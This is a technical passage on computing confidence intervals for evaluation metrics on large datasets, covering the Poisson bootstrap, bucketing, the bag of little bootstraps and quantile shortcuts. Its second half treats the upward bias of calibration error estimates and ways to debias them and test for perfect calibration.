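*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* tests the Poisson bootstrap on the average cost of an ad click in 234 countries, using a computationally intensive one-off join of each user's records as the benchmark. Treating clicks as independent made the standard errors far too small. Keeping each search query's clicks together and treating queries as independent still left them about 10% too small, which would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 92%. The Poisson bootstrap with 1,000 replicates gave standard errors close to the benchmark.

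### A test on Google's traffic

In a 2012 paper, Chamandy and colleagues tested confidence intervals, not just standard errors. They hashed user IDs to create 1,000 synthetic experiments from real data, each with about 1% of a day's Google traffic. In each experiment they split users into a treatment group and a control group and multiplied one outcome in the treatment group by a random factor averaging 1.005. The true effect was therefore a 0.5% relative improvement in a ratio that measures satisfaction with search ads. They computed nominal 90% intervals for every experiment by several methods, with 20, 100 and 1,000 replicates for the resampling methods.

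The delta method understated the variance when it treated queries as the independent unit. It gave the most stable intervals when applied to users after the resource-intensive join. Bootstrap intervals from 20 replicates performed poorly, especially percentile intervals, because each end depends on only one or two replicates. With 1,000 replicates, the delta method had little practical advantage left.

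Chamandy and colleagues also improved the results without drawing more weights, by pairing every treatment replicate with every control replicate. They could do this because the two groups contain different users. With 20 replicates of each, this gives 400 differences instead of 20.

The 1,000 datasets in the experiment overlapped slightly, so independent experiments would have given more variable intervals. The estimated effects were also close to normally distributed, which favours the delta method. The percentile interval might have compared better on a more skewed metric.

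### How many replicates to pay for

A billion records and 1,000 replicates require $10^{12}$ weights. If one core can draw and apply 100 million weights a second, the job takes nearly three hours on one core, or ten seconds on a thousand. Reading the data may take longer than this. In *Efficient Online Bootstrapping for Large Scale Learning*, Qin, Petricek and colleagues (2013) added Poisson weights to a program that trains models on streams. On a dataset of 781,265 examples, the running time depended little on the number of replicates, because much of the work was parsing, which the program did only once per example. They also found that a lookup table of 20 probabilities was enough to draw the weights.

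Storage can be a tighter limit than computation when there are many slices. For Google's million combinations of advertiser and country, keeping two totals for each of 1,000 replicates means storing two billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes.

Fewer replicates make the standard error itself noisier. Chamandy and colleagues show that the estimated variance has a variance of about $2\xi^4/B$, where $\xi$ is the true standard error of the score. The relative error of the variance is therefore $\sqrt{2/B}$. Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so for the standard error it is

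$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{B}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2B}}$$

A small number of replicates $B$ can still give valid coverage if the multiplier allows for the noise in the estimated standard error. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) multiplies the root mean square distance between the replicates and the original score by the critical value of a t distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom instead of 1.96. This works because in large samples the error in the score and the deviations of the replicates behave like independent draws from the same normal distribution. The intervals are wider on average than with unlimited replicates, but only slightly once $B$ reaches 20.

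| Replicates | Weights for a billion records | Relative error of the standard error | Extra average width of Lam's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 22% | 10.9% |
| 20 | $2\times10^{10}$ | 16% | 5.1% |
| 100 | $10^{11}$ | 7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | $10^{12}$ | 2% | 0.1% |

Lam tested the method by estimating the 60th percentile on 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 skewed values. With 10 replicates, 95% intervals covered the true value 80% of the time using the percentile method, 88% using the normal method and 92% using Lam's. With 50 replicates, coverage was 92%, 93% and 94%. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) adds a second layer of resampling to make coverage more accurate. The coverage error is usually negligible on a billion records, but the second layer could be useful for small slices.

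For an overall score on millions of independent units, a few hundred replicates and a t or normal multiplier are enough. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 or more replicates for intervals that use the percentiles of the replicates, but those intervals matter mainly when the metric is skewed.

"Double-or-nothing" weights, which are 0 or 2 with equal probability, can reduce the computation per replicate. Owen and Eckles (2011) discuss them in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*. Like Poisson weights, they have mean 1 and variance 1, but they give a slightly more stable variance estimate. Each weight needs one random bit, so a 64-bit hash supplies the weights for 64 replicates. They are riskier in tiny slices, because in a slice with five positives, all five would get a weight of zero in 3% of replicates, compared with 0.7% for Poisson weights.

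### When users and items both repeat

A weight per user is not enough if other units cut across users. In the Netflix dataset of 100 million film ratings, each viewer rates many films and many viewers rate the same film. Owen and Eckles calculate the variance of the average rating as

$$\frac{56{,}200\,\sigma^2_{\text{films}}+646\,\sigma^2_{\text{viewers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of ratings and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to films, to viewers and to particular combinations of the two. A bootstrap of individual ratings replaces both large coefficients with 1. If the three variances were equal, its standard error would be about 138 times too small. Weighting by viewer would still leave it about nine times too small, because popular films dominate the variance.

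To account for both viewers and films, the bootstrap can weight each rating by the product of two random weights, one drawn from a hash of the viewer and the other from a hash of the film. The resulting variance is slightly too large when viewers and films both have real effects. In the worst case, when neither has an effect, the variance is about three times as large as it should be, which makes the interval 1.7 times too wide. With three crossing units, the variance can be up to seven times too large. A chatbot evaluation has the same structure if many users send the same popular prompts, and it can use the product of a user weight and a prompt weight.

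### Streaming buckets

Chamandy and colleagues proposed a second method that makes far fewer updates. It hashes each user into one of $b$ buckets and computes the score separately in each. A bucket has $1/b$ of the users, so its score varies about $\sqrt{b}$ times as much as the overall score. If $\hat\theta_j$ is the score in bucket $j$ and $\hat\theta$ is the overall score, then

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j(\hat\theta_j-\hat\theta)^2}{b(b-1)}}$$

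With bucketing, each record updates one bucket instead of 1,000 replicates, so a billion records need a billion updates. With $b$ buckets, the standard error has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{2b}$, about the same as the Poisson bootstrap's with $b$ replicates.

But every bucket needs enough data for the metric to behave normally. Chamandy and colleagues show that using more than about $\sqrt{N}$ buckets does not improve the estimate, where $N$ is now the number of users. That allows more than 30,000 buckets for a billion users but only about 30 for a slice of a thousand. With 1,000 positives spread over 1,000 buckets, more than a third of the buckets would have no positives, so their recall would be undefined. Buckets work well for an overall score, but the Poisson bootstrap is safer for small slices and rare positives.

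### The bag of little bootstraps

Some metrics cannot be built from running totals, for instance because each replicate requires fitting a model. *The Big Data Bootstrap* (Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2012) introduces the bag of little bootstraps for such cases. The method draws a few small subsets of the data and bootstraps each one on a single machine. Each resample has the full size $n$ but contains only records from its subset, with counts that add up to $n$. The replicates therefore have the spread of a full-size sample and need no rescaling. The method computes an interval from each subset, then averages the lower and upper endpoints across subsets.

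The saving comes from using fewer distinct records. With a million records, an ordinary resample contains about 632,000 distinct ones, or 632 gigabytes at one megabyte per record. A subset of $n^{0.6}$ records contains 3,981, or about 4 gigabytes.

Kleiner and colleagues compared the two methods on 150 gigabytes of simulated data, fitting a logistic regression to six million records on ten machines that could not hold the data in memory. Five subsets of $n^{0.7}$ records with 50 resamples each gave an accurate result in less time than the ordinary bootstrap took for one resample. That comparison is less relevant to evaluation scores, because their ordinary bootstrap refitted the model on the whole dataset for each resample, whereas a score computed from sums needs only one pass over the data for all replicates.

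Small subsets also work poorly when positives are rare. If 0.1% of a million records are positive, a subset of 3,981 records has about four positives, too few to estimate the uncertainty of recall. A subset of $n^{0.7}$ records has about 16.

The method assumes independent records, so when records are grouped by user, each subset should contain all the records of the users chosen for it. This is feasible because only those users' records have to be gathered in one place. A longer account, *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data* (Kleiner and Talwalkar, 2011), extends the method to time series.

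Later comparisons do not show a clear winner among these methods. *Distributed Statistical Inference for Massive Data* (2018) compared four distributed bootstraps, including the bag of little bootstraps, giving each ten seconds on the same simulated data. All four had coverage below 95% when the data were split into relatively few blocks.

### Quantiles without resampling

A median or a 99th percentile isn't a ratio of sums either, and the ordinary approach would sort every resample. Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify avoid this for independent records in *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022). With a suitable definition, the quantile of a resample is always one of the original values, and resampling only determines which one. The rank of that value in the sorted data has approximately a binomial distribution with $N+1$ trials and probability $q$, where $q$ is the quantile,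 regardless of the values themselves.

Suppose a team wants a 95% interval for the 99th percentile of a million response times. Among the original times, the rank of a bootstrap resample's 99th percentile has a mean of about 990,001 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^6\times0.99\times0.01}\approx 99.5$. The interval runs from roughly the 989,806th to the 990,196th response time, counting from the fastest, so the team only has to sort the times once and look up two values.

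To estimate the difference in a quantile between two groups, the analyst draws $B$ ranks for each group, one per bootstrap replicate, looks up the values at those ranks and subtracts. On two groups of 1,000 with 10,000 replicates, this method took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for the standard Poisson bootstrap. With 100,000 normally distributed values per group, its 95% intervals covered the true difference between 94.9% and 95.3% of the time across four quantiles.

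The binomial approximation is a conjecture that Schultzberg and Ankargren support with simulations. According to Spotify's *Comparing Quantiles at Scale in Online A/B Testing*, most technology companies have avoided the bootstrap for quantiles and used formulas instead. If one user contributes many response times, the binomial distribution is too narrow. In that case, the analyst can keep weighted counts in narrow bands of response time, seeding the weights by user, and read each replicate's quantile from the counts.

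### A shortcut for independent records

When many independent records have the same score, one draw can replace all their weights. The sum of two independent Poisson(1) weights equals $m$ with probability

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\frac{e^{-1}}{j!}\cdot\frac{e^{-1}}{(m-j)!}=\frac{e^{-2}}{m!}\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{m}{j}=\frac{e^{-2}\,2^m}{m!}$$

which is the Poisson distribution with mean 2. Adding more weights in the same way shows that $k$ of them have a total with a Poisson($k$) distribution.

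For a model with 900,000 right answers out of a million, each replicate needs two random draws, one from Poisson(900,000) for the right answers and one from Poisson(100,000) for the wrong ones. If the draws are 900,700 and 99,850, the replicate's accuracy is 900,700/1,000,550 = 90.02%. A thousand replicates take 2,000 draws instead of a billion. F1 needs three draws per replicate, for the true positives, false positives and false negatives. AUC needs two for each score band, for the positives and negatives in that band.

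A single Poisson draw can't replace the sum of the individual weights when records are grouped, because weights within a group are not independent. If one user has 50 right answers, all 50 share one weight, so their total is 50 times a Poisson(1) draw. That total has a variance of 2,500, compared with 50 for a single Poisson(50) draw.

The shortcut works again if we count whole units instead of records. The earlier reading test had 90 passages with ten right answers each and 10 with none, so we should draw the number of right answers from 10 × Poisson(90) and the number of wrong answers from 10 × Poisson(10). But this requires the total for every unit, which is hard to get when a user's records are on different machines.

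Qin and colleagues multiplied each training example's weight $W$ by a Poisson(1) draw instead of drawing from Poisson($W$), because a Poisson($W$) draw is nearly always zero when $W$ is small.

### What current software assumes

Najmi reports that Google has built the Poisson bootstrap into its analysis infrastructure. Public tools offer less control over the independent unit.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes an open-source framework that evaluates language models on Apache Spark, a distributed computing system. The framework attaches a confidence interval to every metric and uses 1,000 resamples by default. Users can choose percentile or BCa bootstrap intervals, or formulas such as Wilson's. On eight worker processes, it scored 100,000 examples in about ten minutes, limited by how fast the model provider accepted requests. It also stores the model's responses, so users can recompute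 metrics without new requests. Recomputing a metric on 50,000 stored responses took 23 to 25 seconds.

Mitra checked the intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets with moderately skewed scores. With 50 records, nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 94.3% for BCa, 91.2% for the percentile bootstrap and 88.7% for the t-based formula. With 1,000 records, all three were within a percentage point of 95%. The simulated records were independent, so the check didn't test how the intervals perform on grouped records. Mitra acknowledges that the framework's significance tests assume independent examples and that it has no clustered tests yet. The bootstrap intervals make the same assumption because they resample individual examples. On a test like DROP, where Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one, a nominal 95% interval that assumes independence would contain the true score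 only about half the time.

TensorFlow Model Analysis, a library that scores models across slices on the distributed system Apache Beam, offers the Poisson bootstrap and the jackknife, which recomputes a metric with part of the data left out each time. TensorFlow's *tfma.ConfidenceIntervalOptions* lists the choice of method as the only option, so there is none for naming the independent unit. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation*, a guide for a toolkit that measures fairness, resamples the dataset with replacement at its original size. The resulting interval is about the population's metric, although the guide suggests reading it as a statement about the sample's metric, which is known exactly.

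*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the bootstrap as the default for engineering experiments, provided that the resampling unit matches the design. If a tool resamples rows, an analyst can meet this condition by first reducing the data to one row per user, as long as the tool can compute the metric from those rows. If that step takes too much computation, the analyst can write the Poisson bootstrap into the query that aggregates the logs. Najmi's version adds a replicate number to the grouping key. For the average cost per click by country, the output has 1,000 rows per country, each with a weighted number of clicks and a weighted cost, and a spreadsheet can compute an interval from them.

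## Intervals for calibration error

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. This matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to price an ad or decide whether to treat a patient. AUC cannot measure calibration, because a model that halves all its probabilities still ranks the records in the same order. Calibration error is harder to put an interval around than accuracy or AUC, because the usual estimate is too high on finite data and the ordinary bootstrap pushes it higher still.

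### The ratio of predicted to observed events

For a system in production, the simplest measure is the calibration ratio. It divides the sum of the predicted probabilities $p_i$ by the number of events that happened, where $y_i$ is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{calibration ratio} = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

Suppose a model predicts clicks on 10 million independent ad impressions. Its probabilities add up to 102,000 and users click 100,000 times, so the ratio of predicted to actual clicks is 1.02. The delta method applies to this ratio of sums, with $p_i - 1.02\,y_i$ as the residual of each impression. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the clicks. A count of 100,000 rare, independent events has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 316$, or 0.32% of the count. The standard error of the ratio is therefore about 0.0032, and the 95% interval runs from 1.014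 to 1.026, which means the model overpredicts clicks by between 1.4% and 2.6%.

If impressions are clustered, for example by user, with a design effect of 4, the standard error doubles and the interval widens to 1.007 to 1.033. Precision depends on the number of clicks, so an advertiser with 100 clicks has an interval of about ±20%, however many impressions it bought.

Large errors can cancel in the overall ratio of predicted to actual clicks. If the model predicts 60,000 clicks on phones and 42,000 on computers, and users click 50,000 times on each, the ratios are 1.20 and 0.84, but the overall ratio is 1.02.

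### Binned calibration error and its upward bias

Errors can also cancel between high and low predictions. To find these, analysts compare predictions with outcomes at each level of probability. Few records share exactly the same prediction, so the analyst groups similar ones into $B$ bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the size of the bins:

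$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of records in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average prediction and $\bar y_b$ is the share for which the event happened. For a language model, the prediction can be its stated confidence in an answer, and the event is that the answer is right. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020), the most popular version uses 15 equal-width bins.

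A perfectly calibrated model has a true error of zero, but its measured ECE is always above zero. Suppose such a model has 1,000 records in ten equal bins, and the outcomes in each bin have a variance of 0.16, as they do when the event has an 80% chance. The observed share in a bin of 100 then has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 4$ points. The gap is as likely to be positive as negative, but the absolute value removes the sign. A normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations, so the model scores about 3.2% on average. With a million records, the standard error in each bin is 0.13 points and the score is about 0.1%. For equal bins with outcome variance $v$, this noise floor is

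$$0.80\sqrt{\frac{vB}{n}}$$

Using ten times as many records lowers the floor by a factor of about three, and using ten times as many bins raises it by the same factor.

The bias shrinks when the true error is large, because the gap then rarely changes sign. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding. If a gap has true size $e$ and standard error $\sigma$, let $z = e/\sigma$ be its size in standard errors. Its average absolute value is

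$$\sigma\Big(2\varphi(z) + z\,\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)\Big)$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is again the area under the curve below $z$. The table applies the formula to the ten-bin example, with the same true gap in every bin.

| True gap | Average ECE, 1,000 records | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
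| 2 points | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 points | 5.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 points | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With 1,000 records, a perfectly calibrated model and one that is off by 2 percentage points everywhere get almost the same estimated calibration error. The bias also distorts comparisons between slices. If a perfectly calibrated model has 100,000 records in 100 equal slices, its estimated error is about 0.3% overall and about 3.2% in a typical slice. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that a model can appear poorly calibrated for a demographic group just because the group is small, which matters when regulators or developers use calibration to judge fairness.

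Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias can also lead to the wrong choice of model. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and used the curves to identify, for each one, the best of three recalibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities after training. The standard ECE picked the best method for only three of the ten classifiers. A version with equally filled bins picked it for seven. That version uses as many bins as possible while the observed shares still rise with the predictions.

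### Why the ordinary bootstrap makes the bias worse

A percentile bootstrap, which resamples the records, recomputes the ECE and takes percentiles of the replicates, includes sampling noise twice. In the example with 1,000 records, each bin's observed gap already contains noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, and resampling adds independent noise of the same size. Variances add, so a replicate's gap has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points around the true value of zero, and the replicate ECEs centre near $0.80 \times 5.7 = 4.5\%$.

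The percentile interval then runs from about 2.7% to 6.4%, although the true error is zero. Replicates cannot be negative and almost none equal zero, so coverage for a perfectly calibrated model is close to zero. More data does not raise the coverage. With a million records, the interval narrows to about 0.08% to 0.20% but still excludes zero.

Subtracting the bootstrap estimate of the bias also removes too little, because the replicates lie 1.3 points above the score but the score lies 3.2 points above the truth. Sadatsafavi and colleagues explain that such corrections treat the observed gap as the true one, and folding has less effect on a gap that is already away from zero. Their alternative estimates the true gaps by shrinking all the observed gaps by a common factor until the formula above, averaged over the records, gives the measured error. It returns zero if the measured error is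 below the noise floor. In their simulations, this removed the most bias of the four corrections they tried, but it slightly increased the average size of the estimation error when there was little bias to remove.

The ordinary bootstrap is adequate when the true error is far above the noise floor, such as 5 points with a million records. It may not be adequate when the error is near zero, which is where developers hope the error is when they most want an interval.

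### The debiased squared estimator

Squaring the gaps makes the bias easier to remove. The square of an observed gap is, on average, the square of the true gap plus the variance of the noise, and the data provide an estimate of that variance. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse an estimator from meteorology that subtracts it:

$$\widehat{E^2} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b-\bar p_b)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

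If the event happens 70 times in a bin of 100 records with a prediction of 80%, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0021. That leaves 0.0079, a gap of 8.9 points instead of 10. If it happens 84 times, the correction reduces the squared gap from 0.0016 to 0.0002, a gap of about 1.6 points. If it happens 80 times, the result is negative. Negative values are needed to balance the positive ones when the true gap is zero.

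Kumar and colleagues prove that the debiased estimator needs a number of records proportional to $\sqrt{B}$ to get within 50% of the true squared error, while the uncorrected estimator needs a number proportional to $B$. These results require every bin to receive a fair share of the records. Roelofs and colleagues found that equally filled bins gave less bias than bins of equal width, since neural networks tend to put most of their predictions close to 100%.

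Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, use an almost identical estimator, in which $\ell_2$ refers to the squaring. They write it in terms of residuals $u_i = y_i - p_i$ and multiply each residual by every other one in its bin:

$$T=\frac1n\sum_b\frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{i\neq j}u_iu_j=\frac1n\sum_b\frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2-\sum_i u_i^2}{n_b-1}$$

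Two different records have independent noise, so the product of their residuals averages to the squared true gap. The second form needs only each bin's count, sum of residuals and sum of squared residuals, which machines can add up in one pass.

Both versions assume independent records. If one user has several records in a bin, their noise is correlated and the bias returns. When a user's records are spread across machines, a simple fix is to hash users into two halves, compute each bin's gap separately in each half, multiply the two gaps, and average the products over the bins. The halves have no users in common, so the noise cancels on average, and no machine needs to gather a user's records. This makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large when the model is perfectly calibrated.

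The ordinary bootstrap still fails when the estimator is debiased. The debiased estimator leaves out squared residuals, but a resample contains copies of the same record, and multiplying a residual by its copy reintroduces them. The bootstrap replicates therefore centre on the uncorrected estimate.

### Why the distribution changes when the true error is zero

Write a bin's observed gap as the true gap $g$ plus noise $\varepsilon$. Its square is

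$$(g+\varepsilon)^2 = g^2 + 2g\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

If $g$ is much larger than the noise, the term $2g\varepsilon$ dominates the error. It is symmetric and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, like the error of an average. If $g$ is zero, only $\varepsilon^2$ remains, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Summing over many bins and removing the average of $\varepsilon^2$ gives an approximately normal estimate in both cases, but with very different spreads. With $v_b$ as the outcome variance in bin $b$, the standard deviation of $T$ under perfect calibration is about

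$$s_0=\frac{\sqrt{2\sum_b v_b^2}}{n}$$

For a million records in 100 bins with a variance of 0.16, $s_0$ is 0.0000023. If every bin has a true gap of 5 points, the standard deviation is 0.00004, about 18 times as large. The same standard error formula does not work for both cases, and the analyst does not know in advance which one applies.

The absolute version of ECE has a related problem because the absolute value has a kink at zero. The problem arises whenever a model is calibrated for part of the population, even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) constructs intervals for this version of ECE by replacing the kink with a smooth curve.

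### An interval that can include zero

Sun and colleagues combine the two distributions in one procedure. For a 95% interval it works as follows.

1. Divide the range of predictions into bins of equal width and compute $T$.
2. Compute $s$, the standard error for a miscalibrated model. Its square is $1/n$ times the sum of two quantities: the variance of the squared bin gaps, and four times the average of each squared gap multiplied by its bin's outcome variance.
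3. Compute $s_0$, the standard deviation under perfect calibration.
4. Replace $T$ with zero if it is negative. The interval is $T \pm 1.96s$, provided that its lower end is at least $T/2$. If it is not, the lower end is $T - 1.645s$ when that is below $T/2$, cut off at zero, and $T/2$ otherwise.
5. Include zero itself only if $T$ is less than $1.645s_0$. Then take the square root of both ends to return to the scale of the gaps.

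The next table gives approximate results for equally filled bins with an outcome variance of 0.16.

| Records | Bins | Highest estimate consistent with zero | Interval if the estimate is 0 | Interval if the estimate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.4% | 0 to 4.5% | above 0, up to 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1.3% | 0 to 1.7% | 4.1% to 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 0 to 0.25% | 4.9% to 5.1% |

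The entry "above 0" means that the data rule out perfect calibration but cannot put a useful lower limit on the error.

In the main simulations by Sun and colleagues, each dataset had only 100 records and the target was 90% coverage. They generated 1,000 datasets for each level of miscalibration in three settings. Their intervals reached the target, while the bootstrap fell far short of it for models with small errors. Two other general-purpose methods, one of them subsampling, also reached the target, but with much wider intervals. With 1,000 records, the coverage of their intervals stayed at or above the target for every number of bins they tried, except when they used ten bins with heavily skewed predictions.

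With few bins, the normal approximation in step 5 makes coverage slightly too low. For ten equal bins, $T$ follows a shifted chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. When the model is perfectly calibrated, $T$ exceeds the threshold about 6.7% of the time instead of 5%, so coverage at zero is about 93%. Using the chi-squared percentile in place of the normal one fixes this.

The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Sun and colleagues examined a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. Its debiased calibration error estimate was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, but their own interval was 0 to 8.3%, which is compatible with perfect calibration. They also tested the stated confidence of four open language models on 100 business ethics questions. The usual ECE with 20 bins was 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0%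 and 7.2%, and only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. With five records in each of 20 bins, the noise floor would be about 14%, although real confidences cluster in fewer bins, which lowers it.

The guarantee requires the true gap to change smoothly with the prediction. The number of bins must also grow faster than the fourth root of $n$, which is about 32 for a million records, but more slowly than $n$. The evaluation data must be separate from the training data. When Sun and colleagues scored an overfitted image classifier on its own training images, the estimated calibration error was close to zero.

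### Testing for perfect calibration

Step 5 is already a test, since an estimate above $1.645s_0$ rejects perfect calibration at the 5% level. Simulation gives a test for any calibration measure, including the ordinary ECE:

1. Keep the model's predictions and discard the outcomes.
2. Draw a new outcome for each record, using its prediction as the true probability.
3. Compute the calibration measure on the simulated outcomes.
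4. Repeat about 1,000 times and find the 95th percentile.

The simulated models are perfectly calibrated by construction, so noise enters their ECE only once. In the example with 1,000 records, the 95th percentile of their ECE is about 4.5%, so a measured ECE of 4% is within the range expected from a perfectly calibrated model. *T-Cal* (2022), a test built on a debiased squared estimator, also sets its threshold by simulation. It had nearly the same power as the formula of Sun and colleagues in their comparisons, but the formula is faster to compute. When records are grouped, drawing the outcomes independently makes the threshold too low.

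A nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample is small. Roelofs and colleagues simulated how much data it takes to detect miscalibration while limiting false alarms to 5%. They needed more than 10,000 records to detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. The four language models above were each tested on 100 questions, so even a large error could have gone unnoticed.

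At a million records, by contrast, the threshold in the table is 0.2%. Hardly any real model is that well calibrated, so the test will reject almost every one. It is more useful to fix a tolerable error in advance, such as 1%, and check whether the whole interval lies below it.

### What binning hides

Debiasing removes the noise, but errors inside a bin can still cancel. Suppose a model predicts 50% for every record, apart from differences in the sixth decimal place, and events always follow the predictions just above 50% and never follow those just below. A bin with equal numbers of both shows a gap of zero, but the probabilities are wrong by about 50 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues prove that any set of bins has a case with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. They also prove that the binned error never exceeds the true error.

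Real models can show a milder version. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the estimated error was about 2%, and with finer bins it was at least twice that. Noise also raises an uncorrected estimate as the number of bins grows, so comparing estimates across bin counts requires a debiased estimator.

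Finer bins cannot solve the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no estimator of the squared calibration error is accurate for every population. For any estimator and sample size, there is a population for which the estimator's average is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is a probability in the middle of the model's range of predictions. This bound is 0.125 at $c = 0.5$. An interval for the true error therefore always depends on the assumption that similar predictions have similar gaps. This is plausible for most models, whose predictions vary smoothly, but the data cannot confirm it.

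Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins. It sorts the records by prediction and averages the products of neighbouring residuals:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}u_{(i)}\,u_{(i+1)}$$

Its expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and it approaches the true value as the data grow. Its margin of error requires no smoothness assumption but is wide. At 95% confidence, it is 0.0031 for a million records, more than the squared error of a model that is off by 5 percentage points everywhere (0.0025). On a million records with an outcome variance of 0.16, the accompanying finite-sample test rejects perfect calibration only when the estimated error reaches about 2.5%, compared with 0.2% for 100 bins. The measure uses only one pair per record, while a bin of 10,000 records supplies about 50 million. The extra pairs help only if the gap is nearly constant within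 the bin.

### Smooth ECE and other alternatives

Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it, the method smooths the residuals with a bell-shaped kernel that reflects at 0 and 1. With kernel $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, the measure is

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac1n\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right|dt$$

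A search sets the kernel width $\sigma$ to the value that equals the calibration error computed with that width, so the analyst does not choose it, and worse-calibrated models get wider kernels.

Smooth ECE still takes an absolute value and is still biased upward. If predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model has a smooth ECE of about 3% on 1,000 records and about 0.3% on a million. A thousand times as much data reduces the bias only tenfold, because the kernel narrows as the error falls. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves the same cube-root rate for a related measure, the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them calibrated.

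The review suggests bootstrapping smooth ECE, but resampling adds noise to data that already has sampling noise, as it does with binned ECE. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a plain bootstrap to compare a model's smooth ECE on its worst slice with its smooth ECE on all the data. The smaller slice has the larger bias, so its smooth ECE would tend to be higher even if the model were perfectly calibrated on both. Gaps of many points are still convincing, but small gaps need the simulation test.

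Another measure, the cutoff calibration error, uses neither bins nor smoothing. It is the largest total residual over any range of predictions, divided by $n$. To find that total, the analyst sorts the records by prediction, keeps a running sum of the residuals, starting from zero, and subtracts the sum's lowest value from its highest. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that an analyst can verify from data, without assumptions about the population, whether this error is below a chosen limit. For a perfectly calibrated model with an outcome variance of 0.16, the measured error averages about 2% on 1,000 records and 0.06% on a million. The measure weights each gap by the share of records it affects, so a large error on rare predictions has little effect on it.

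*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error as an ordinary average. The method fits a recalibration function on one part of the data and applies it to the rest. For the absolute error of a yes-or-no prediction, each held-out record contributes the outcome minus the prediction if the function raises the prediction, and the prediction minus the outcome if the function lowers it. If the function gets every direction right, the estimate equals the true calibration error on average. Mistakes in direction can only reduce that average, so the estimate is a lower bound on average. On a benchmark with known true errors, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for binary predictions.

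This gives a one-sided interval. With a single split and a fixed function, the ordinary or clustered standard error formula applies to the contributions, and the lower end of the interval is a valid lower limit on the true error. With half a million independent held-out records and an outcome variance of 0.16, the margin is about 0.11 points. An upper limit still requires a smoothness assumption.

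### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures of probability forecasts avoid these difficulties because they are averages of one number per record. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, and log loss penalises a low probability for what actually happened:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac1n\sum_i\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

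The estimates have no upward bias, the usual standard error applies, and a clustered standard error or the Poisson bootstrap allows for groups. For a model that correctly predicts 80% for every record, the results are:

| Measure | If the event happens | If it does not | Average | 95% interval, 1,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | ±0.015 | ±0.0005 |
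| Log loss | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.500 | ±0.034 | ±0.0011 |

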